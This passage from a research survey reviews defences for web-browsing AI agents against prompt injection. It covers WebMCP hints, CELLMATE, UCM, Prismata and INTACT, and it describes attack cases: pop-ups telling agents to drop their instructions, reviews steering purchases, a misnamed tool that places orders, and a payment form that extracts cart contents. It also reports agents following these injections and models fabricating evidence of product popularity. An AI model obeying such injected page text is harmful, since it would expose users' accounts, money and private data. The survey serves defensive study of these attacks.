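|---|---|---|---|
| untrustedContentHint | The output may include text from users or other outside sources | Treat the output with more suspicion | Leave it off, so that hostile text gets less scrutiny |
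| readOnlyHint | The tool doesn't change anything | Call the tool without asking the user | Set it on a tool that places orders |
| consequentialHint | The action is serious or hard to reverse, such as a money transfer | Ask the user first | Leave it off a tool that transfers money |

The site's developers set all three, so a hint is only as reliable as they are honest and careful. An agent can safely act on a hint that makes it more cautious, because a fraudster gains little by making it suspicious. It shouldn't become less cautious because of a read-only hint or the lack of a warning unless it has some other reason to trust the page owner.

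Honest developers can get hints wrong too, for example by forgetting that a product lookup also returns reviews. The untrusted-content hint applies to a tool's whole output, so the shop's price and a customer's review would get the same label. Owners could label the regions of an ordinary page more precisely, but agents would still depend on the owner to label them correctly.

Some of the advice to agent builders would have them trust hostile sites too much. Chrome for Developers tells builders to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or hints clearly indicate otherwise, so a fraudster can turn off this precaution by mislabeling a tool. It also tells them to mark off the output of tools that carry the untrusted-content hint, but its sample system instruction treats all WebMCP output as untrusted, which is the better approach for a browsing agent.

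An embedded agent can rely more on the hints, because the developers who installed it also wrote the tools. Chrome for Developers (2026) offers a demonstration extension that always trusts hints, to show developers the difference hints make. An agent with that setting would be easy to deceive on arbitrary sites.

### Advice to site owners and to agent builders

Much of the two sets of guidance deals with the same problems from opposite ends.

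| Problem | Advice to site owners | Advice to agent builders |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party text in outputs | Set the untrusted-content hint | Mark the text as data, and scan it for hostile instructions |
| Actions with consequences | Set the read-only and consequential hints correctly | Ask the user to confirm, unless a tool is clearly read-only |
| Other origins | Share tools only with origins you trust | Limit the agent to origins relevant to the task |
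| Long text | Keep each output under 1,500 characters and each description under 500 | Reject any response over a set limit |
| Calls the user didn't intend | Have the tool ask for the user's input while it runs, a feature in the draft specification | Have a second model compare each call with the user's request |

A fraudster will ignore the advice to site owners, so the builders' precautions have to work without it. Some precautions, such as the limits on length and origins, are ordinary code, while others depend on how a model responds. *Spotlighting*, for example, means marking untrusted text so that the model treats it as data. The builder can put tags around the text, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can make the rest of their text appear to be outside the tags. Encoding the text in Base64, which rewrites it as letters, digits and a few symbols, prevents this but uses about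 33% more tokens. With either method, the model still processes the attacker's text and may be influenced by it.

The second model, or *critic*, works much like Chrome's User Alignment Critic. Chrome for Developers suggests that the critic compare the user's request with the tool's name and the values the agent plans to send, typically without reading untrusted content. It should also check that the agent sends personal information only when the tool needs it. This works well on an honest site, where a function's name reveals more about an action than a click does. On a fraudster's site, the name is untrusted content too, and the critic can't detect that a tool named checkPrice actually places an order.

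### CELLMATE and the meaning of a request

A site that offers tools gives agents a better way to use it but doesn't block the other ways. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) instead checks what the browser sends to the site's server, whichever button the agent pressed. The team, mostly from the University of California San Diego, built it as a Chrome extension that works with any browsing agent.

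Rules about clicks are hard to write because the same screen position can be a delete button on one page and empty space on another. Rules about navigation are easy to get around. In an early experiment, researchers blocked the agent Browser Use from opening Hacker News directly, but it reached the site through a search engine.

A click that changes something on a site normally makes the browser send the server a message called an HTTP request. These requests have more stable meanings than clicks do. For example, a particular request to the code-hosting service GitLab always adds an SSH key, a credential that gives its holder access to the account. A rule forbidding that request applies no matter how the agent came to make it.

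For each site, CELLMATE needs an *agent sitemap* and a set of policies. The sitemap lists the requests that matter for security and gives each a name, such as ViewCart or PlaceOrder. The policies allow these actions, deny them, or allow them under a condition. Meng and colleagues expect a site's developers to write both and publish the sitemap at a standard address. A company's administrators could also write policies, as could volunteers like those who maintain ad blocklists.

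### A $50 limit on an Amazon order

Suppose the user asks an agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. Using the researchers' example rules for Amazon, CELLMATE would proceed as follows:

1. **Identify the site.** A language model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and names amazon.com. If the user hadn't named a shop, CELLMATE would grant no access.
2. **Choose the policies.** The model reads the request and Amazon's list of policies. It picks one that allows viewing the cart and one that allows orders up to a maximum amount, which it sets to 50.
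3. **Ask the user.** A dialog shows both policies and the $50 limit. The user can change them, and they stay fixed once the user approves.
4. **Allow the cart.** The agent opens the cart. The request matches ViewCart, so CELLMATE lets it through.
5. **Record the total.** The sitemap specifies where the checkout page displays the total. CELLMATE saves this figure because the page will be gone by the time the browser sends the order.
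6. **Check the order.** The agent presses the button, and the browser prepares a request that matches PlaceOrder. CELLMATE compares the saved total with 50. It allows a $49 order and blocks a $51 one.

If text in a product review misleads the agent into trying to add another item, the browser has to send an UpdateCart request, which neither policy allows. The attacker can't persuade a model to ignore this rule, because no model decides whether to apply it.

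The example condition allows a total of exactly $50, though the user asked for less. It would also allow two $49 orders, so CELLMATE has an optional counter that can limit the agent to one order. If an agent changes a quantity and orders before the page has updated the total, the check would use the old total. The researchers' temporary solution is to slow the agent down between actions.

### What the evaluation measured

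Meng and colleagues first tested how well models choose policies. They adapted 209 tasks for shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, and two researchers labelled the smallest set of policies that each task needed. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 chose exactly that set in 94–100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of site. For 32 shopping tasks that also required values such as a price limit, the models got both the policies and the values right in 81–97% of tasks.

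Some mistakes gave the agent too little access, so the task would fail. Others gave it too much, which the user would have to notice in the dialog. CELLMATE shows that dialog once per task, before the agent has read any page, so users should tire of it more slowly than of SOPGuard's pop-ups.

The researchers then tested CELLMATE against attacks on GitLab. The user's tasks were to comment on an issue and to upvote one, and the policies allowed only reading and writing issues. The researchers wrote 12 scripts that carried out the attackers' goals directly, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's SSH key, rather than trying to mislead an agent into doing so. CELLMATE blocked all 12 scripts.

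The scripts match Zverev and colleagues' worst case, so the result should hold for any model. However, all 12 goals required actions the policies didn't allow, so the test confirms that CELLMATE enforces its rules but doesn't estimate what share of real attacks those rules would stop. Meng and colleagues excluded the same benchmark's Reddit attacks because most aimed to post a harmful comment, and commenting was part of the user's task.

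CELLMATE's checks slowed browsing slightly. A sequence of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without CELLMATE. With it, the same sequence took 14.94 seconds when the sitemap had 100 entries (7.25% longer) and 16.02 seconds when it had 300 (15% longer). The delay would be hard to notice because an agent usually spends much more time waiting for its model.

### Who writes the rules

The biggest obstacle is writing correct rules for every site and keeping them up to date. The researchers built a GitLab sitemap with 51 entries by hand. If developers add a new kind of request and forget to list it, CELLMATE doesn't make the agent any safer for that request. Redesigning the checkout page may also stop the system from finding the total, unless developers gave that element a permanent label.

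Meng and colleagues compare the work to writing documentation for a site's programming interface, and note that developers already publish other security rules for browsers. They also argue that most sites won't offer MCP tools soon, because even encrypted connections took about two decades to reach a majority of sites. The same argument applies to agent sitemaps, which need just as many sites to take part and, unlike WebMCP, don't have browser makers promoting them.

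A fraudster could also publish rules. Meng and colleagues leave malicious policies out of scope, so a browser that adopted CELLMATE would need a way to decide whose rules to accept. They do consider a user who mistakenly sends the agent to a hostile site. If that site tries to redirect the agent to the user's email, CELLMATE blocks the redirect because email isn't part of the task. The site could still try to collect whatever private information the agent already has.

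Rules are easiest to provide when one organisation controls both the sites and the agents. In the earlier example of the support worker, the company's policy could let the agent read complaints and send replies but not issue refunds. Even if a customer's complaint misled the agent completely, the agent could not issue a refund.

The same complaint could still mislead the agent into putting another customer's address in its reply. CELLMATE would allow the reply because the policy permits replies, and it doesn't check what they contain or track whether a stranger's text led the agent to write them. SOPGuard wouldn't stop this leak either, because the address stays within one origin.

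## Hiding the parts of a page that its owner did not write

SOPGuard and CELLMATE miss leaks within one site because neither separates what a company wrote on its pages from what its customers wrote. Two defences from July 2026 make that separation within a page. Untrusted Content Masking (UCM) hides everything the page owner can't vouch for and lets the agent ask narrow questions about it. Prismata infers who wrote each part of a page, then removes or disables whatever the task doesn't need. Both assume the page's owner is honest.

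### The case for trusting page owners

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) treats content as untrusted if the page owner cannot vouch for it, whichever origin it came from. On a shop's page, that covers reviews and marketplace listings as well as adverts. The agent still reads the shop's own menus, prices and buttons, so the method's guarantee holds only if the owner hasn't put hostile text there.

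Nikolić and colleagues argue that any defence that promises security has to trust something, and that an honest site owner is a modest assumption. They say opening an outright malicious site is unsafe anyway, because the page can do harm as soon as it loads. They also cite a finding that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains. Established organisations run most of these domains and have good reason not to attack their own visitors.

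The point about malicious sites is weaker than it looks, because a browsing agent misled by a hostile page can use the user's other accounts. In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy confines such a page to its own site unless the browser has a flaw. The traffic figure isn't conclusive either, since an agent comparing prices may open small shops its user has never heard of. Nikolić and colleagues suggest relying on UCM only for sites on a trusted list, kept by the browser or the user, and using less certain defences elsewhere.

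Honest owners also differ in how much they help. An *active* owner labels the parts of each page that outsiders wrote, while a *passive* owner adds no labels. Labelling need not take long. When the researchers labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, they needed only 15–30 CSS selectors (patterns that pick out elements of a page) per site. Developers who offer WebMCP tools can already do something similar with the untrusted-content hint, which Google (2026) tells agent builders to take into account.

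An owner may have reasons to mislabel content without wanting to attack anyone. In a discussion of agentic browsing minuted by W3C (2025), a developer pointed out that a publisher that doesn't want machines crawling its site would want to mark all its content as untrusted and all its adverts as trusted. An agent that accepted those labels would ignore the articles and trust the adverts.

### Placeholders and typed questions

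On a labelled page, UCM hides each untrusted element and shows a placeholder with an identifier and often a description, such as "review". It does the same for content that arrives after the page loads. The agent still sees the layout, the menus and the prices, which is all it needs for a task such as filtering shirts by size.

If a task depends on hidden text, the agent can question a second model, the *quarantined model*, which reads the text but can't act on the page. The agent must specify the type of answer: yes or no, a whole number, a decimal, a date, or one option from a list the agent supplies. UCM takes this idea from earlier work. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that a whole number can convey a quantity but not a command, because a command needs free text.

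Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a kettle if its three latest reviews average at least four stars. The shop has labelled its reviews, including their star ratings, as untrusted.

1. The agent sees the kettle's name, price and buy button, followed by three placeholders, review:1 to review:3.
2. For each placeholder, it asks how many stars the reviewer gave and requests a whole number from 1 to 5.
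3. The quarantined model reads each review in a separate, fresh conversation. It writes a few sentences of reasoning, which the agent never receives, and then an answer.
4. Program code passes on the answer only if it has the right type.
5. The agent receives 5, 4 and 3, works out an average of 4 and buys the kettle.

If the third review contains an instruction to open another site, the agent doesn't see it, because it receives only the number 3. An agent could undo this protection by asking for the hidden text one letter at a time, so UCM allows at most five questions about each element and ten options per question.

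A reviewer can still influence the average, but someone who controls one of n reviews, each scored from 1 to 5, can shift it by at most 4/n. That is 1.33 stars with three reviews and 0.04 with a hundred. This limit depends on the separate conversations, because without them one hostile review could also change the scores the model reports for the others.

### What masking costs, and what it stopped

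Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a bank, an email service, a shop and a forum, and labelled every element as trusted or untrusted. Each site had ten tasks, half of which needed text that masking hid. They ran three agents, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and found that masking did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. With masking, the median cost of a task was 1.05 to 1.84 times the undefended agent's, and it rose more when the agent had to ask questions. About 15% of tasks cost less, which the researchers attribute to a less cluttered page.

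These sites contained no attacks. The researchers tested security separately on a copy of GitLab, with the older Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent. The attacker could post an issue on the site and had 12 goals, such as deleting a project. Attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a defence written into the agent's prompt, and never with UCM.

The 0% attack success rate follows from the design, so it should hold for other models and more skilful attackers, provided the labels are right. To measure the effect of a wrong label, the researchers left the issue's description unmasked, and attacks then succeeded 6% of the time. The test is too small to distinguish this from the 8% for an agent whose only defence is its prompt, so one missing label may leave an agent about as exposed as that one.

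On GitLab, typed answers were not enough for four of the 41 kinds of task, which needed free text that somebody else had written, such as a contributor's email address. For these, UCM lets the quarantined model return text if the user approves it first. With this fallback, the agents did as well as undefended ones.

The fallback is less convenient when most of the work involves free text. A support worker's agent can't answer a complaint without knowing its contents. With UCM, the worker would have to check the text that the quarantined model extracts from each complaint, which may take nearly as long as reading the complaint.

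Masking reduced task completion more in a later test. Zverev, who also co-wrote the UCM paper, and colleagues ran UCM with five newer models on 28 simulated websites. In 41 tasks, the agent could choose its actions without knowing any untrusted or private data. Undefended agents completed 53–88% of these tasks, depending on the model, and agents with UCM completed 34–57%. This version of UCM had no fallback for free text, which probably explains much of the difference.

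### False answers of the right type

A typed answer can still be wrong, even though it can't carry an instruction. If the agent asks for a star rating, a wrong rating gives an attacker little more than an ordinary fake review would. A wrong answer matters more when it determines which item the agent acts on.

For example, suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a GitLab project called dotfiles. Other people can name projects, so UCM hides the names. The agent asks the quarantined model about each project in turn, "Is this project name dotfiles?", and picks the first one for which the model answers yes. If an attacker's project name misleads the model into answering yes, the agent invites the colleague to the wrong project.

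Nikolić and colleagues looked for such cases by assuming an attacker who could choose every answer. Most of the attacks they found only wasted the agent's time. Two affected security: the wrong-project case and a similar one in which the agent gives the wrong person access. Both require the attacker to anticipate the user's task. The researchers suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering.

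UCM blocked every injected instruction in the benchmark by Zverev and colleagues, but masking offers little protection when the attacker supplies false data that the agent needs for its task. In six scenarios of this kind, the attack succeeded in 43–63% of runs with UCM, depending on the model, and in 40–80% without any defence. For two of the five models, the rate was slightly higher with UCM.

Their own defence, SPIDES, also hides untrusted text, but tracks what happens after the agent uses it. Once the agent chooses to reveal a hidden item, the harness asks the user before any action that could use the user's accounts, because the revealed text may have influenced the agent. Unlike UCM, SPIDES also restricts where the agent can send data that a site's owner has labelled as private.

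No attack succeeded against SPIDES in the test, including attacks that used false data. SPIDES asked the user for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, and the test assumed that the user always judged these requests correctly. Users who approve too many requests would weaken this result, as they would SOPGuard's.

### Pages that nobody has labelled

For passive owners, Nikolić and colleagues had a language model write the labels. A model that reads the page to find hostile text could fall for it, so they first replaced all the text with a note of its length. The model saw only the page's structure, including tags and class names such as "post-content", and proposed selectors for the parts that outsiders had probably written. (UGCBuster, the tool that Kaya and colleagues built for chatbots, looks for similar regions but lets its model use clues in the text.)

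The researchers compared the results with their own labels, counting kinds of element rather than individual elements. The model missed none of the untrusted kinds on Reddit, about 7% on Booking.com, where many class names are meaningless strings, and about 10% on GitLab. It also masked some of the sites' own elements.

This is good for a labeller that can't read the page, but it doesn't preserve the guarantee. In the GitLab attack test, some attacks needed only one unmasked element to succeed. An attacker can look for a kind of element that the model misses and post there.

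### Prismata, which reads the page from the root down

Villa and colleagues designed Prismata for sites whose developers add no labels. It sits between the browser and the agent and changes the copy of the page that the agent receives.

Every element in the DOM has a chain of ancestors that leads back to the root. A shop's password-reset button might be inside an account menu, which is inside the page header. Before the agent receives the page, Prismata uses a model to decide whether each link, button and form field belongs to the user's task. It gives the model only the task and that element's chain. A review further down the page isn't part of the password button's chain, so the review's author can't influence the decision about that button.

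A "Reply" button under a review is harder because its chain may pass through text that the reviewer wrote. A second check therefore goes through the tree from the root, one level at a time. It often comes to a clue, such as the heading "Reviews" or the class name "review-card", before it reaches the review. Prismata then labels that part of the page as users' content, locks the label and applies it to everything inside.

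The rule comes from an integrity model that K. J. Biba published in 1977. If an element has trust level t(e), Prismata requires

t(child) ≤ t(parent).

Nothing a reviewer writes in a review can raise the review's trust level to that of the shop's own text. When the two checks give different results for what the agent may do with an element, Prismata applies the stricter one.

Prismata uses a separate model, which receives only the user's request, to select which kinds of author the task needs content from. If the user wants to order the best-reviewed kettle, Prismata might remove the adverts, leave the reviews readable but not clickable, and disable the password-reset button. A review could still mislead the agent into trying to reset the password, but program code would reject the click.

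#### How often the clues are missing

The scheme fails if an outsider's text is in the chain above a button and no clue comes before it. To find out how common this is, Villa and colleagues surveyed 5,664 saved pages from more than 1,500 popular sites. They used language models to identify outsiders' content and the first clue to each piece.

| Content from outsiders | Number | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
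| All pieces found | 90,408 | 100% |
| With something inside that an agent could click or fill in | 1,086 | 1.2% |
| The same, but with no clue beforehand | 94 | 0.10% |
| The same, leaving out ordinary links | 15 | 0.017% |

Leaving out the links is reasonable only if a site follows the convention that opening a link changes nothing. Some sites break this convention, for example with a link that deletes an item.

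The survey supports the design, but the 0.1% is a share of all the content that outsiders wrote, most of it harmless. It doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, because an attacker who finds one unprotected place on a popular site can post there every time. The model may still choose the right label there, and a wrong label affects only the elements below the attacker's text.

#### Pop-ups and ordinary tasks

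Villa and colleagues tested Prismata in WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini. The attacks were three kinds of pop-up that resembled adverts and were designed to make the agent click. They counted an attack as successful if the agent used the hostile content.

| Condition | Attacks that succeeded, without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed, without Prismata | With Prismata |
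|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop-up offering a shortcut | 63.9% | 2.1% | 11.2% | 24.4% |
| Pop-up claiming the task was finished | 92.5% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 24.8% |
| Pop-up telling the agent to drop its instructions | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5% | 0.7% | 4.5% | 23.0% |
| No attack | – | – | 29.9% | 26.6% |

Without an attack, Prismata lowered the agent's task completion rate by 3.3 percentage points, a loss of about one in nine of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. The loss might be larger or smaller for a stronger agent. Prismata also raised the cost of model calls for a set of 20 tasks from $1.11 to $1.62, even though it reused its earlier decisions about similar pages.

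The pop-ups are a favourable test for Prismata, because few tasks need adverts and it can remove them entirely. A hostile review is a harder test when the agent has to read reviews, and there is little evidence on how well Prismata handles that case. In a second benchmark, where attacks tried to make the agent use a site's own features against the user, none succeeded with Prismata, but this is weak evidence that it helps because only one succeeded without it.

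### A record of which script wrote each element

UCM depends on labels and Prismata on clues, and Iqbal objects to both July defences because a page can change while it is open. For example, a shop may label its review section correctly but not know that a chat widget's script has added a button to the checkout page. Iqbal's October 2026 proposal, INTACT, instead records which script created or changed each element.

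A browser doesn't keep such a record, and it counts whatever a script adds to the shop's page as the shop's own. Iqbal crawled the landing pages of 1,270 sites in September 2026 and compared the browser's view with INTACT's record. On average, the browser attributed 10% of a page's elements to third parties, and INTACT attributed 22.7%. The browser missed 58.7% of the third-party elements and 90.3% of those that accept typed text.

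#### One element at a time

INTACT also limits how much of the page the model sees at once. A normal agent sees the whole page, so text in one place can lead it to click somewhere else. INTACT first has a model pick the relevant part of the page, then presents that part to a model one element at a time. Each call to the model contains the user's request, that element's markup and a log of the actions chosen so far, but no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click, type or select.

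Code ties each decision to the element the model saw. It also checks what the element can do in a browser, so a decision to click an ordinary paragraph has no effect. If a third party created or changed the element, INTACT asks the user before acting.

Iqbal illustrates this with a checkout page that displays a payment company's form in an iframe. The company wants to know what the customer is buying, but the same-origin policy stops its scripts from reading the cart, so it uses text in the form to ask the agent for the names of the items. A conventional agent, which had read the whole page, typed them in. INTACT's model did not have the item names when it reached that field, and the user would have to approve any typing in the form.

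#### Attacks on copies of real pages

Iqbal placed attacks in saved copies of 1,091 real pages and told the model to follow any instruction it found, even one that conflicted with the user's request. A conventional planner, which sees the whole page, followed the attack on 73.1% of the pages. With INTACT, 12.8% of attacks led to a planned step, and each of those steps would at most have triggered a request for the user's approval.

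Almost all of those steps involved the attacker's own element, such as a "Continue" button that looked like the next step of a form. The user might well approve a click on such a button. But users would get fairly few approval requests from INTACT, since the plans for 979 of the 1,091 tasks would have needed no approval when there was no attack.

The main drawback is slower planning, which took a median of 83 seconds per task, compared with 2.5 for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running calls in parallel would reduce this to about 12.5 seconds. The model calls cost about twice as much as the conventional planner's, but still less than half a cent per task.

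The effect on ordinary tasks is less certain, because Iqbal's test produced plans but did not carry them out. A language model judged whether each plan used suitable elements. It approved the conventional plan but not INTACT's in 3.7% of tasks, and could not decide on about a third of each planner's plans. INTACT also can't compare values in different elements, so it would struggle to choose the cheapest of three kettles.

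INTACT trusts whatever the site itself serves. If a shop's server sends customers' reviews as part of the page, INTACT treats them as the shop's own text, while UCM and Prismata are designed to recognise them as customers'. Isolation still prevents a review from directing a click on the buy button, but a link inside the review would count as the shop's, so the agent could follow it without asking the user. A combined defence could use INTACT's record to identify what scripts add and the labels from UCM and Prismata to identify what customers write.

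### Where the guarantees stop

The three defences make different promises, and each promise has its own condition.

| Defence | What it prevents, even if the agent would obey any text it reads | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| UCM | Instructions in third-party content reaching the agent | Every third-party element has the right label |
| Prismata | Use of elements outside the task | No attacker's text influenced the labels on those elements |
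| INTACT | One element's text choosing an action on another element | Scripts on the page don't tamper with the record |

#### Hostile owners

None of the three covers a hostile owner. A fraudster can write the menus that UCM leaves visible and the headings that Prismata uses as clues, and INTACT would attribute all of this text to the site. An agent can also leave an honest site without noticing. UCM lets it click a placeholder that hides a link, and the link may lead to a page whose owner nobody has checked.

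SPIDES handles this case more cautiously by treating everything on a site outside the user's trusted list as untrusted and ignoring any labels there. A fraudster therefore can't gain trust by labelling their own page, unless the user has put the site on the list by mistake.

#### Wrong labels

A wrong label does the most damage in UCM, because the exposed text reaches an agent that can act on the whole page. In Prismata, the limits on other elements still apply, so mislabeling a review shouldn't unlock the password button, though a wrong decision about the button itself would be serious.

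Villa and colleagues compared six models' decisions with an expert's on 20 pages. On average, the expert also allowed at least 93% of the elements that each model allowed. The rest may be mostly harmless, but the average doesn't show whether they included a dangerous button.

When INTACT can't identify the script behind a change, it treats the changed element as untrusted. This happened with 1.6% of the elements that scripts had created or changed. INTACT's recording code runs inside the page, where a hostile script could interfere with it, so Iqbal proposes moving this code into the browser.

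#### Images

Agents that work from screenshots can also read text in pictures. UCM hides images the same way it hides paragraphs, so a customer's photo is no threat if it is labeled correctly. Prismata filters only text, and Villa and colleagues acknowledge that hostile images could still mislead an agent that uses it. INTACT's planner receives markup but no pictures, which protects it from hostile images but makes it unsuitable for tasks that depend on appearance.

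#### Reviews that the agent has to read

If the user wants the best-reviewed kettle, the agent has to consider the reviews, including any fake ones. UCM limits how far one review can shift an average, but a seller can post many. Prismata would leave the reviews readable because the agent needs them for the task. Villa and colleagues put fake reviews outside their scope, calling them a moderation problem that long predates web agents.

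The problem may be worse for agents than for people, because an agent can act on a bad recommendation within seconds. Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, replaced real products with invented ones in saved web pages and asked 12 models for shopping advice. Models recommended the invented product in up to 27% of cases when one search result was altered, and the rate reached 73.8% when the top three were altered. Models that reasoned before answering did no better, and often made up evidence of the product's popularity.

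A participant in the W3C discussion thought a merchant who persuades an agent to buy a more expensive sweater "seems less scary" than one who can read the user's email. That ranking makes sense for a single purchase, and it matches what these defences are designed to prevent. But manipulated recommendations could affect many more people, because a seller can influence them without access to anyone's account.

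Defences against misleading reviews have to weigh evidence instead of restricting the agent's actions. *ANTIDOTE* (2026) addresses reviews that repeat general praise without describing the product, which can change an agent's ranking. It groups claims about specific features, so that repeating a claim adds less weight. A seller who invents specific features would still be hard to catch.
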